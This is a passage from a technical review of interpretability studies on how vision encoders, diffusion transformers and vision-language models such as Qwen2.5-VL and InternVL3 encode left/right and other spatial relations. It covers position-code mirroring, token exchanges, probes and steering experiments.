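|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Left of" only | 82% | 55% | 81% | 50% |
| "Left of" and "right of" | 92% | 64% | 91% | 44% |

In the first row, 50% means the model still recognises both objects but gets their order right only by chance. In the second row, an answer counts as correct only if both valid captions rank above all others. Most failures there (63–75%, depending on the model and the terms removed) had the right objects in the wrong order. Removing the terms therefore mainly impaired direction, and is unlikely to have broken the encoder as a whole.

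The slope also appeared with four-by-four images, where accuracy on new pairs reached 98%, and in a small model trained to write the caption word by word. Scenes with three objects are a harder test because the middle object is right of one neighbour and left of the other. A two-layer encoder trained on such scenes ranked all three correct captions on top for 82% of images, but this fell to 28% without the content–position term in its first layer.

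A rotary position code adds no position vector to the tokens, so this slope can't arise. The model still generalised to new pairs and again developed heads that favour one side. Yamamoto and colleagues found two substitutes for the slope. Every object's key contains the same constant, and rotating it by an angle that depends on position turns it into a position signal. The head also mapped different objects to keys close to a single line, so rotation affected them all in much the same way.

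These encoders are far simpler than those used in practice. In a deeper version with MLPs, Yamamoto and colleagues still found the slope in the first layer using an approximate calculation, but they expect that other mechanisms contribute there. They also don't know how the text encoder distinguishes four sentences once it has to handle both "left of" and "right of". A one-layer text encoder failed at this, and they could not readily interpret the two-layer one that succeeded.

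### Drawing a stated layout

An image generator has the reverse task of turning a relation described in words into positions. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small generators on prompts such as "red square is above and to the left of blue circle". The prompts covered three shapes, two colours and eight directions, with several wordings for each direction.

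A diffusion transformer starts from random noise and removes it gradually, here in 14 steps. At each step, the image tokens get information from the prompt through cross-attention, where the queries come from the image and the keys and values come from the words. The text encoder turns the words into vectors, so it determines what information the image tokens can get from each word. Wang and colleagues compared T5, a large pretrained language model whose vectors mix information from the whole sentence, with an encoder that gives each word a fixed random vector plus a code for its place in the sentence.

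Both versions learned the task. Over a broad set of prompts in the training format, the largest generators drew the right relation in 84% of images when prompts were encoded with random vectors and in 81% when they were encoded with T5. Without the code for word order, accuracy with random vectors was 21%, because "square above circle" and "circle above square" then give the generator the same words with no information about their order.

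With random vectors, the generator used two cross-attention heads in sequence. Head 8 in layer 2 connects the relation word with positions on the canvas. For "above", its match scores increase from the bottom of the canvas to the top, and its map for "below and right" is the sum of its maps for "below" and "right". The head is active from the first denoising step, before the image contains anything, and marks the region where the first object in the sentence belongs. A few other heads connect the second object with the relation word.

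Head 3 in layer 4 then links the marked region to the right shape word. It is most active between steps 4 and 8, and it works the same way regardless of the relation in the prompt or which object comes first. To test the order of the two heads, Wang and colleagues computed the output of the layer-2 head, added it to plain position codes, and fed the result to the layer-4 head. This was enough to make the marked locations attend to "square". Without the mark, the attention pattern was weak.

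Removing the layer-2 head's access to the relation words lowered relation accuracy from 67% to 33%. Removing the layer-4 head's access to the object words lowered shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. Other heads had negligible effects in either test. The two heads have separate roles, but neither fully accounts for the model's accuracy. Guessing among eight relations would give about 13% accuracy, so the remaining 33% means some directional information must still reach the image by another path.

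In the T5 version, by contrast, hiding the relation word from the image tokens had little effect, while hiding the second shape word lowered accuracy on shape, colour binding and relation by 50%. T5 has already combined the relation with the second shape word before the generator reads it. Wang and colleagues split that word's vector into contributions from the second shape, its colour, the first shape and the relation. The relation accounted for about 12% of the vector's variation in T5's output and 21% after the generator's first processing of the text.

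They could edit this contribution directly. For a prompt that placed a blue circle to the lower left of a red square, they subtracted the "lower left" part from the vector for "square" and added three times the "lower right" part. The objects moved to match without changing shape or colour. A head in layer 3 turns the relation part of the word's vector into a slope across the canvas. The T5 version therefore represents direction on the canvas much as the other version does, but it gets both the relation and the shape from one word.

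The difference appears when the wording of a prompt changes slightly, but not on prompts in the training format. The table gives relation accuracy for the largest models, including a version with CLIP's text encoder.

| Prompt format | Random vectors | T5 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "square is left of circle" (training format) | 84.3% | 80.8% | 75.9% |
| "square is left of the circle" | 86.2% | 49.8% | 78.2% |
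| "the square is left of the circle" | 83.3% | 52.9% | 79.4% |
| "square left of the circle" | 84.2% | 40.0% | 76.8% |

The T5 version still drew the correct shapes when "the" was added before the second object. But the addition shifted the vector for that object's word along the directions that represent relations, and the generator placed the shapes as if the prompt had described a different layout. Averaged over all eight relations, the first object ended up 34 pixels to the left of the second on a canvas 128 pixels wide. Without a bias, this average would be close to zero.

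Wang and colleagues attribute this fragility to the generator reading everything from one word, but their results with CLIP's encoder suggest that doing so doesn't have to make a generator fragile. A smaller generator with that encoder also depended mainly on the second shape word and hardly at all on the relation word, yet it coped well with an added "the". Fragility also depends on how much an irrelevant word disturbs the part of the vector that carries the relation.

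Evidence from a full-sized generator is limited. Wang and colleagues applied the same methods to PixArt-Sigma, which handles relations so poorly that only 8 of 30 object pairs gave usable results. When they hid words one at a time in the prompt "A dog is on the left of a human", they found that most of the spatial information came from the relation word and some from the nouns. Three heads had suitable slopes, but that only makes them candidates.

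### What pretraining contributes

The T5 and random-vector generators reach similar accuracy using different circuits, and the choice of text encoder determines which circuit develops. Lepori and colleagues found something similar among vision transformers that shared a size and basic design but differed in earlier training. DINO and its successor DINOv2 learn by producing matching outputs for altered copies of an image, and MAE learns by filling in hidden patches. The last column shows accuracy on computer-rendered scenes of 3D objects on a table, without further training.

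| Earlier training | Images (millions) | Two stages? | Discrimination | Matching | Rendered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | Clear | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2 | 142 | Yes, less clean | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet labels | 14.2 | Loosely | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% |
| DINO | 1.28 | No | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% |
| MAE | 1.28 | No | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% |
| None | – | No | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |

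MAE shows no clear stages but scores higher than the ImageNet network on both tasks, so high accuracy doesn't imply a staged computation. Stages also don't guarantee that a solution generalises, since DINOv2 shows two stages on the rendered scenes too but performs at chance there. Lepori and colleagues suspect that the amount of pretraining matters more than the type, because the two networks pretrained on the least data lack stages. This is only a guess, because there are few networks and they differ in both the amount and type of pretraining.

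They also tried to produce stages in networks that had not been pretrained, using only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour. One extra training signal rewarded the network for keeping shape and colour in separate parts of its vectors at layer 3. Another rewarded attention within objects in layers 3 to 5, between the objects of a pair in layers 6 and 7, and, in the matching task, between pairs in layers 8 and 9.

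| Extra training signal | Discrimination, test accuracy | Matching, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 50.1% |
| Separate shape and colour | 94.6% | 54.4% |
| Staged attention | 93.9% | 50.1% |
| Both | – | 94.1% |

Either signal was enough for discrimination, but matching needed both. With staged attention alone, the network reached 66.1% accuracy on its training images and stayed at chance on new ones, which suggests it memorised the training images. Even with both signals, accuracy on new combinations of shape and colour was only 77.4%.

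The signal for separating shape and colour also gives the network each object's shape and colour, which the ordinary task doesn't provide. That information can't explain the whole gain, because the signal helped little without staged attention. Further tests removed parts of the attention signal. Without the reward for attention within objects, accuracy fell by only about four points, but without the reward for attention within pairs, it fell to chance. The network therefore needs usable object representations and a way to pass information between the objects it has to compare, but it mostly doesn't need the specific attention pattern that marks the first stage in CLIP.

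Earlier training may help by teaching a network which patches belong together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to decide from two patch vectors, x and y, whether the patches show the same object. The best probe multiplies the vectors together:

score = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b),

where W₁ and W₂ project each vector onto a few dimensions, b is a constant and σ converts the result into a probability. A simple example shows why a product works better than a sum. If cup patches have the value +1 and plate patches −1, the sums are 2 for two cup patches, −2 for two plate patches and 0 for one of each, and no single threshold separates the matching pairs from the mixed one. The products are 1, 1 and −1. Attention scores are also products of this sort, so a network could use the same information to direct attention.

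On photographs from ADE20K, always answering "different" is right for 72.6% of patch pairs. The probe reached 90.2% with DINOv2-Large, 84.2% with a network trained on ImageNet labels, 82.9% with CLIP and 76.3% with MAE. Because these networks share the same basic architecture, Li and colleagues conclude that grouping depends on the training objective. MAE scored poorly here but did well on Lepori and colleagues' tasks. Although the two studies used MAE networks of different sizes, a network doesn't seem to need a strong grouping signal from pretraining to score highly after further training.

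The grouping signal changes with depth. Li and colleagues tested DINOv2 on an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. Early layers grouped patches by surface appearance, and middle layers separated the individual objects. Later layers increasingly grouped all the cars together, while position information faded. A step that has to distinguish two identical cups would therefore work best with input from the middle layers.

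The evidence that the network uses this signal is weaker than the evidence that the signal exists. Attention weights correlated with the probe's scores at only 0.16 and 0.20 in the two layers shown. When Li and colleagues shuffled the part of each vector that the probe reads at layer 18, a retrained readout's score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and DINOv2's own training error rose from 0.618 to 0.675. They say this doesn't establish a causal link between grouping and performance on other tasks, and they didn't test relations.

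*Objects as Addresses* (2026) relies less on trained probes and looks for the same-object signal in the network's own attention. It compares queries with queries, keys with keys, and queries with keys inside each frozen head. A high query–key score directly affects what information one patch receives from another.

The probe's high average accuracy also conceals a strong effect of distance. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how often a probe groups two patches of the same object when they are d patches apart. The probability fits the curve

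P = a·e^(−d/λ) + c,

where λ sets how quickly grouping weakens, a is the size of the part that fades and c is the level that remains at long range. In DINOv3, for objects covering at least 64 patches, the probability fell from 0.74 for patches less than three apart to 0.50 for those more than 22 apart. The curves for smaller objects were almost the same, so distance matters more than size. But large objects contain more distant pairs, and accuracy on pairs within one object fell from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for the largest. The decline also appeared in CLIP and on a second set of photographs.

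Some decline is expected, since neighbouring patches look alike. Singal emphasises the part that doesn't fade with distance, which seems to reflect an object's class. The probe was about 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, and matching the pairs for distance or size did not remove this gap. A simple measure of similarity between patch vectors showed a gap of only 5 to 6 points.

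Each object in Lepori and colleagues' images covers four patches, which is the easiest case for grouping. A long table or two matching cups would be harder for the perceptual stage. A model could then get a relation wrong because it had not separated the objects properly, even if its comparison step worked.

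## Tracing left and right to the vision encoder or the language model

A model that has separated the fork from the plate still needs information about which is on the left. That information could come through any of the three routes by which position enters a vision-language model.

| Carrier | Effect of flipping the photograph |
|---|---|
| Patch content | Reverses the pixels in every patch |
| Encoder's position code | Gives the fork's patches column numbers from the other side of the grid |
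| Language-side positions (the numbers and order of the visual tokens in the language model) | Moves the fork's tokens to other places in the sequence |

Flipping the photograph changes all three carriers, so researchers can't tell from a reversed answer which one caused it. To find out, they have to edit one and leave the others unchanged. In the two most detailed studies, Enhao Cui and colleagues edited position codes without changing the image, and Kelly Cui and colleagues exchanged visual tokens between images.

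### Removing a position code

The simplest edit is to remove the column or row numbers. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?*, did this by setting them to zero in different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows the model's accuracy on What'sUp photographs with four answer options, split by the correct answer.

| Edit | Left | Right | On | Under |
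|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 91.3% | 100% | 83.5% |
| No columns in the encoder | 1.0% | 1.0% | 35.9% | 54.4% |
| No rows in the encoder | 46.6% | 78.6% | 32.0% | 29.1% |
| No columns in the language model | 60.2% | 90.3% | 98.1% | 79.6% |

The model needs the encoder's columns to answer "left" or "right" correctly, but it does about as well or better without the language model's columns. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that columns serve horizontal judgements and rows serve vertical ones. The table only partly supports this, because removing the columns also lowers accuracy on "on" from 100% to 36%. The division is clearer in another model, LLaVA-OneVision. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled its encoder's columns, accuracy was about 48% for left and right but 92% for "on" and 84% for "under".

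Guessing among four options would give 25%, so an accuracy of 1% means the model's errors were systematic. It may have swapped left and right, or it may have stopped choosing either. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, so removing the code shows that the model depends on it, but not that the code determines the direction.

Removing too much position information tells us even less. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the position numbers of all word and image tokens in the language model, accuracy on these photographs fell to about 3%. But accuracy on questions about object attributes also fell, from 91% to 2%, so the model could probably no longer process the question.

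### Mirroring the encoder's position code

Enhao Cui and colleagues reversed the code instead of removing it. With W columns numbered from 0, they replaced each patch's column number w with

w' = W − 1 − w.

On a 12-column grid, a fork in column 2 gets the number 9, and a plate in column 8 gets the number 3. The pixels don't move, and the language model receives the visual tokens in their original order. The researchers then compared the model's answer with its answer for a photograph they had actually flipped.

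The algebra of rotary codes explains why this edit should reverse direction. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Images Like Texts*, analyse a simplified attention layer with two objects of one patch each. Let q be the fork's query and k the plate's key, both as complex numbers, and write q · k* = a + bi. If the objects are m columns apart, the fork's token receives the plate's value vector with the weight

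- a cos(mθ) + b sin(mθ) if the fork is on the left,
- a cos(mθ) − b sin(mθ) if the fork is on the right.

This leaves out the step that makes attention weights sum to one. Suppose a is 1, b is 0.5, cos(mθ) is 0.8 and sin(mθ) is 0.6. The weight is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 when the fork is on the left and 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 when it is on the right. Mirroring the columns changes the offset m to −m, which keeps the cosine the same and reverses the sign of the sine. The fork's token then receives a weight of 0.5 instead of 1.1, as it would if the fork were on the right.

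In the example, the part that distinguishes left from right (0.3) is smaller than the part both arrangements share (0.8). Li, Zhao and colleagues argue that this imbalance contributes to errors. They increased the slower rotation frequencies to strengthen the distinguishing part, which raised Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy on one half of What'sUp from 53.2% to 58.3%. Most gains on other tests were below two percentage points. They didn't test whether reversing the code reverses the answer.

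Enhao Cui and colleagues tested models on the 383 left/right questions in CV-Bench, using both the original photographs and flipped versions. The two middle columns of the table show how often a model gave the same answer for both versions. The last column shows results for an edit to the language model, and counts only questions that the model answered correctly for both versions.

| Model | Match with the encoder's columns mirrored | Match without an edit | Answers changed by mirroring column positions in the language model |
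|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.2% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 89.6% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.2% | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| InternVL3-2B | 84.3% | 19.8% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 87.5% | 46.0% | 0.5% |

The result holds for rotary codes (Qwen2.5-VL), learned absolute codes (InternVL3) and a combination of both (Qwen3-VL). Qwen2.5-VL-3B is the least convincing case. It often answers "left" to both a photograph and its flip, which explains the 46% match without any edit. The mirrored code changed all of its correct "right" answers but only 62% of its correct "left" answers, so part of the effect comes from its bias toward answering "left".

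High agreement was partly predictable because, apart from the position code, a ViT treats patches almost identically wherever they are. Mirroring the code is therefore close to moving every patch to the opposite column without reversing its pixels, then putting the resulting tokens back in their original order for the language model. The result is useful because it shows how little the unchanged carriers of left-right information, patch content and language-side positions, shift the answer back.

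The opposite edit gave a consistent result. The researchers flipped the pixels but kept each patch's original column number in both the encoder and the language model. The answer differed from the flipped-photograph answer on 84% of questions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 91% in Qwen3-VL-4B and 76% in InternVL3-2B.

### Mirroring and shuffling in the language model

A language model could determine direction from the visual tokens' position numbers or from their order in the sequence, so Enhao Cui and colleagues edited each separately. Mirroring the position numbers changed at most 2.8% of answers in any model or setting.

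This is a weak test for Qwen2.5-VL because its language model represents columns with very slow rotations, so mirroring the columns changes no angle by more than 0.0062 radians (about a third of a degree). In InternVL3-2B, the same kind of edit changed the angles by 0.32 radians on average (about 18 degrees), and the answers still hardly changed.

Reversing the left-to-right order in which tokens arrived, while keeping each token's position number, changed 2.3–2.9% of answers in the two Qwen2.5-VL models. Reversing the order of the rows, which should not affect left and right, changed slightly more (3.7–4.4%). In Qwen3-VL-4B, the left-to-right reversal changed 0.3%.

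These results seem at first to fit an earlier experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B. In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly shuffled all the visual tokens before passing them to the language model. Accuracy on the 2D half of CV-Bench fell only from 56.6% to 56.3%. They conclude that the language model treats an image largely as an unordered bag of tokens. They argue that this happens because visual tokens have much longer vectors than words (lengths of roughly 10 to 1,000, against 0.3 to 1), which weakens the effect of position on attention.

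But the shuffle doesn't remove all position information. The encoder has already processed each token, so the token can still carry its own row and column wherever it ends up in the sequence. The benchmark is also a poor test for this model, because an accuracy of 56.6% leaves little room for a drop. When Qi and colleagues retrained the model with all 576 visual tokens averaged into one, the largest drop on three benchmarks was only 8.5%.

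They therefore drew their own test images of coloured shapes and wrote questions whose answers depend on position, such as "Is the circle below the square?" Shuffling the tokens sharply lowers accuracy on this benchmark. The language model in LLaVA-1.5 must therefore get some information from token positions, whereas Enhao Cui and colleagues found almost no effect in their three model series.

The two findings can both be right, because the models differ and a random shuffle separates neighbouring tokens that a mirror keeps together. Some of the drawn-shape questions are also about where a single object is in the image, such as which colour is at the bottom. Shortcuts in CV-Bench can't be the whole explanation, because mirroring the language-side positions also changed at most 1.5% of left/right answers on What'sUp's controlled photographs.

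The order in which the language model receives image tokens does matter when the vision encoder can't supply the layout. Enhao Cui and colleagues cut photographs into a left and a right tile, which InternVL3-2B encodes separately, and withheld the small overview image that normally accompanies them. Swapping the two tiles lowered accuracy on left/right questions from 66.7% to 63.0%. The drop is small, but the model's preference for the correct answer also clearly weakened.

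### The last global block

The encoder of Qwen2.5-VL has 32 blocks. In 28 of them, each patch attends only to patches within a local window. The other four (blocks 7, 15, 23 and 31, counting from 0) use global attention, so every patch can attend to every other. Each block applies the rotary code again, so an experimenter can mirror it in some blocks and leave it unchanged in the rest.

| Blocks with mirrored columns in Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Left/right answers changed |
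|---|---|
| All 32 | 95.4% |
| The four global blocks | 95.4% |
| Block 31 alone | 72.5% |
| Global blocks 7, 15 and 23 together | 18.7% |
| The 28 windowed blocks | 6.7% |

The small effect of the windowed blocks is unsurprising, because a fork and a plate are often in different windows. It is harder to explain why the last block has a much larger effect than the three earlier global blocks, which could compare the same patches. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the last block alone had the full effect.

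The experiment shows which rotations the output depends on, but not where direction first appears. Earlier blocks may already have recorded the columns in the tokens, and the last block may overwrite or outweigh that record. The experiment also doesn't locate the comparison between the fork and the plate, which may happen later.

### Direction or disruption

Mirroring the columns also disturbs the encoder, so Enhao Cui and colleagues compared mirroring with the half-grid shift and with random shuffles. The table shows how the shift changes two arrangements on a 12-column grid.

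| Arrangement | Original columns | Mirrored | Shifted by 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork left of plate, in opposite halves | 2 and 8 | 9 and 3 | 8 and 2 |
| Fork left of plate, in the same half | 1 and 4 | 10 and 7 | 7 and 10 |

The mirror reverses the objects' order in both rows, while the shift reverses it only in the top row. Yet the shift changed 78–84% of left/right answers, compared with 83–95% for the mirror.

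In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B, the shift changed answers more often when it reversed the objects' order than when it preserved the order, by 46 and 50 percentage points respectively. InternVL3-2B showed the opposite pattern. The shift changed 83% of its answers when the order reversed and 97% when it didn't, so the model may rely more on which half of the picture the fork is in.

The main evidence that answers follow the objects' order therefore comes from the random shuffles, where reversing the order mattered in all four models with this control. Even there, the experiments don't show whether answers depend on the order itself or on which half of the picture the fork lands in.

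Mirroring the encoder's columns also harms abilities unrelated to left and right. It lowered counting accuracy by 16 and 18 percentage points in the two Qwen2.5-VL models, while flipping the image itself did not change accuracy. Mirroring the columns probably harms counting because each patch keeps its original pixels while its neighbours change sides, so contours no longer join up.

When the models read a printed word, mirroring the columns reversed the order of the letters and also made the letters themselves harder to recognise. The models never read the word correctly, but about a third of their attempts began with the first letters of the word spelled backwards, compared with 3–4% that began with the reversed letters of an unrelated control word.

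Another test, which did not use two-option questions, also supports the view that the edit really changes direction. In photographs with objects of the same kind on both sides, the researchers asked the Qwen2.5-VL models to draw a box around the one on a given side, such as the person on the left. With mirrored columns, about 57% of the boxes matched the box for the photograph that was actually flipped, compared with 4–6% without the edit. Random disruption would rarely produce that box.

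### Above, below and depth

The evidence for the encoder's code is weaker for vertical relations. Mirroring the rows in the encoder changed roughly half of the above/below answers on CV-Bench in most models, and 70% in InternVL3-2B. Half of the answers would also change if the edit only destroyed the vertical information and the model guessed between two options. However, mirroring changed more answers than other rearrangements of the rows did, by 20 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 27 in InternVL3-2B. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

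On What'sUp, where the vertical options are "on" and "under", mirroring the rows changed 78–84% of answers. Patch content may also matter for these relations, because a photograph of a mug on a table shows contact and support. Turning the patches upside down alters those cues, while a left-right flip leaves them mostly intact.

To test this, Enhao Cui and colleagues flipped the photographs vertically and restored the original row numbers. The answers differed from those for the flipped photographs in only 36–65% of cases, versus 92–98% in the horizontal test. Part of the gap exists because even a real vertical flip often leaves "on" or "under" unchanged. A stricter count used only questions the model answers correctly both ways up, and counted only answers that returned to the original. By that count, the difference was clear only in InternVL3-2B. The test also compares support with a projective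 relation, so it doesn't show whether the difference comes from the vertical axis or the type of relation.

When judging depth, a model could use the encoder's rows as a shortcut, treating higher objects as farther away. On 314 CV-Bench depth questions, mirroring the rows changed 44% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers, and mirroring the columns changed 20%. Answers that followed the shortcut changed more often (51%) than answers that went against it (17%).

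The shortcut therefore seems to depend on the row code, but the experiment doesn't show that mirroring the rows reverses the shortcut. Other rearrangements of the rows changed fewer answers, but 94% of those changes were also towards calling the higher object closer, almost the same share as with mirroring. The overall effect was weaker in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and the difference between shortcut-following and other answers did not reappear on EmbSpatial-Bench.

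### Strips of background

Every patch has a position code, including patches that show only tablecloth. Kelly Cui and colleagues found that background patches also carry information about the order of objects, and that models use this information.

The researchers trained probes on the visual tokens of three objects in a row to predict whether each object was on the left, in the middle or on the right. The probes were almost perfect on new images. When applied to the background, they mostly gave the tokens above and below an object the same label as the object. The labels formed vertical strips across the image, or horizontal strips when the objects were in a column.

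To test whether this information affects answers, the experimenters used an image with a red, a green and a blue square from left to right. The question asked for the colour of the square to the left of the green one, so the correct answer was "red". In a second image, the red and blue squares were swapped. They took the red square's tokens from the right side of the second image and put them into the left side of the first, then moved the blue square's tokens from the left side of the second image to the right side of the first. Each colour stayed where it was in the language model's sequence, but its tokens now came from an image in which it was on the other side.

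Exchanging only the tokens of the squares didn't reliably change the answer. Exchanging the whole strips, including their background, changed it to "blue". In Qwen2-VL-7B, this worked from the encoder's output up to about layer 24 of the language model. The strip exchange made the encoder's position information conflict with the language-side positions, and the answer followed the encoder's information, which agrees with the mirroring results.

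The probes read position from the object tokens, so those tokens contain position information even though the smaller exchange failed. It may have failed because the background tokens still had the original order and outweighed the object tokens. The strips are also coarse, since each is four tokens wide on a grid 12 tokens wide, and together they span two thirds of the image's width.

Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced one object's visual tokens with the other's, and the average probability of the correct direction fell only from 0.909 to 0.858. They conclude that one object's tokens are enough to determine the relation, but the surrounding background may also have preserved the answer.

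The strips probably arise from the position code. Gemma-3-4B adds a learned absolute code to the patches at the start, and its strips are present before any attention. Qwen2-VL-7B uses a rotary code, and its probes are at chance at the start of the encoder and reach full accuracy by layer 10, with strips forming over the same layers. The last block can still be important in Qwen2.5-VL even though position information appears early, because a probe can read that information long before the last step that determines the output.

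If every patch in a column shares a column code, a probe might be detecting "column 3" instead of "leftmost object". Kelly Cui and colleagues distinguished between the two by shifting the row of squares within the image.

| Layout | Left third of the image | Centre | Right third of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted left | Left and middle squares | Right square | Empty |
| Shifted right | Empty | Left square | Middle and right squares |

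The square at the centre is the rightmost in one layout and the leftmost in the other. A probe trained on both layouts learned to label it correctly in each, which would be impossible if only absolute columns were encoded. A probe trained on one layout usually failed on the other, so its labels depended partly on absolute position. Exchanging strips between the layouts also gave substantial probability to both the answer predicted by absolute position and the one predicted by order, except for vertical arrangements in Gemma-3-4B, where exchanging strips at the encoder's output had no effect.

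### Order that the language model rebuilds

Kelly Cui and colleagues next removed the encoder's information about the squares' order while keeping their colours. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square centred in an otherwise empty image, and the background tokens with tokens from a blank image. Every square's tokens then carried the same position information from the encoder, and only their positions in the language model differed.

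| Model | Squares | Shapes | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 60% | 62% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57% | 64% | 54% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 62% | 51% | 19% |

Before the edit, these models scored at least 96% on all three tasks. Most of their accuracies after the edit were above chance (33%), so the models could still recover some of the order. But Qwen2-VL-2B scored 19% on pictures of real objects, which is below chance, so the edit may have done more there than remove order.

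The researchers then exchanged only the squares' tokens between two such runs, one layer at a time. In Qwen2-VL-7B, this changed the answer in layers 11 to 20 of the language model but not in earlier layers. The language model had built a record of order in its middle layers and stored it in the objects' own tokens instead of across strips. The researchers repeated the test with shifted layouts and found that this record contained almost only relative order, whereas the encoder also provides absolute positions. The record is one source of the object indices that later appear at the text tokens.

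Pixtral-12B, however, seems to build the order in its language model rather than its encoder, even under normal conditions. Exchanging whole strips changed the answer only in layers 8 to 17 of the language model, the same layers in which exchanging the squares alone worked after the removal. Pixtral was also the weakest of the five models on these tasks, with accuracies of 55–63%.

Qwen3-VL-8B is probably not another exception, even though exchanging strips at the encoder's main output had no effect. That edit misses the encoder features that reach the first language-model layers through this model's extra connectors. Exchanging strips from layer 1 of the language model onwards did have an effect, although the language model's own record appeared only in layers 12 to 23. Mirroring the position code inside the encoder affects both the main output and the features sent through the extra connectors,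 which explains why that edit worked so well in the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B.

### Strengthening the order signal

If weak information about order causes errors, strengthening it should correct some of them. Kelly Cui and colleagues tried this on everyday photographs from COCO-spatial. They multiplied the probe directions by a strength α between 1 and 15 and added them to all visual tokens, leaving the questions unchanged. They counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it under both orderings of the two options.

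With the best strength for each item, the edit corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4B's failures and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions. The order directions therefore have an effect beyond that of an arbitrary disturbance of similar strength.

These are upper limits, because choosing the best α for an item requires knowing its correct answer. With the same α for all items, the edit corrected 27% and 43% of failures. The researchers also chose α on some failures and tested it on the rest, separately for horizontal and vertical relations. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the edit corrected 32% of the held-out horizontal failures and 38% of the vertical ones. For Gemma-3-4B, it corrected 22% and 29%, but there were only 41 horizontal items, and random directions corrected 17% of them.

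Counting only repaired failures also misses the correct answers that the edit breaks. When the researchers applied the edit to every question at a strength of 6, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 70.9%, but Gemma-3-4B's rose only from 52.7% to 53.6%. The edit broke 18.5% of Gemma's previously correct answers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised Qwen's accuracy to 75.2%, higher than with the edit, but lowered Gemma's to 46.4%.

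The directions transferred across image sets. Directions learned on What'sUp corrected 48% of Qwen's horizontal failures on COCO-spatial, compared with 47% for directions learned on COCO-spatial itself. Directions for left and right also corrected a third of the failures on above and below, about as many as the vertical directions did. Kelly Cui and colleagues suggest that the two axes share a code for first and second.

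How the edit helps is less clear. The formula, as written, adds the same vector to every visual token, which doesn't directly widen the difference between tokens on the left and tokens on the right. The gains show that the answer is sensitive to these directions, but not that the edit repairs the order of particular objects.

### A main route and a backup

Results differ on how well the backup works. After Enhao Cui and colleagues removed the column code from the encoder, left/right accuracy fell to 48–50% on two-option questions, which is chance. But Qwen2-VL-7B still named the correct square 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, after Kelly Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's information about order.

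The methods of removal probably account for much of the difference. Giving every patch the same column number disturbs everything the encoder does, and the language model must then use what is left to find the objects in a cluttered photograph. The other method supplies clean tokens for three separate squares on a blank background, so the language model only has to work out their order.

The results on photographs also suggest a backup. Without the column code, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B each answered fewer than 50 questions correctly for both a photograph and its flip. Mirroring the language-side positions and token order together changed about 30% of those answers, compared with almost none when the encoder's code was intact. The evidence is weak because it comes from so few questions and a damaged encoder.

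Spatial training doesn't have to improve the encoder, even though the encoder plays the main role in supplying direction. Enhao Cui and colleagues swapped encoders between Qwen2.5-VL-3B and SpatialLadder, a version of it with further spatial training. SpatialLadder scores 8.0 percentage points higher on the 2D spatial questions in CV-Bench. The original encoder with SpatialLadder's language model gained 9.2 points, while SpatialLadder's encoder with the original language model lost 4.1. The loss could come from a mismatch between parts that had adapted to each other, but the gain suggests that the original encoder already supplied enough information. Swapping the two objects in the question also leaves many of the remaining errors unchanged, so a better direction signal might not correct them.

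Most of the models have two sources of information about spatial order. The encoder supplies the main one through its position code, and the language model can form a second from the positions of the visual tokens. The second source is easiest to detect when the first is missing, and there is less evidence that it affects answers in an intact model. For vertical arrangements, where the encoder's signal is weaker, exchanging tokens has more effect in the same middle layers, which suggests that the language model adds to the signal there.

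Whether a model relies more on its vision encoder or its language model to tell left from right depends on the architecture. Pixtral relies mainly on its language model. Mono-InternVL, which builds most of its visual processing into the language model, may also depend more on language-side positions. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled positions in its language model, accuracy on What'sUp fell from 37% to 10%, compared with 22% when they shuffled its patch position code. The starting score is too low for this to be strong evidence on its own, but it is a reason not to assume that the encoder dominates in every vision-language model just because it does in Qwen and InternVL3.

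## Finding the object indices a vision-language model uses

A vision-language model has to attach each position to the correct object, whichever part of the model supplies left and right. This is one form of the binding problem. An image of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as an image of a blue square and a red circle. If a network represented an image only by adding up vectors for its features, both images would have the same sum, red + blue + square + circle, and the network couldn't tell them apart.

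A conjunctive code avoids the problem by giving each combination of features its own unrelated vector. With 16 colours and 16 shapes, that takes 256 vectors, and nothing the network learns about red squares helps it with red circles. A compositional code needs only 32 vectors because it reuses the same "red" for every red object, but the network has to keep track of which features belong to the same object.

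Image patches solve part of this problem, since a patch from the red square can hold both its colour and its shape. But to answer "What colour is the square?", the model has to get from the word "square" to the square's patches and retrieve their colour, not the circle's. An object index would make this possible. It is a vector that represents one object by its place or order, regardless of what the object looks like.

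### Binding IDs in language models

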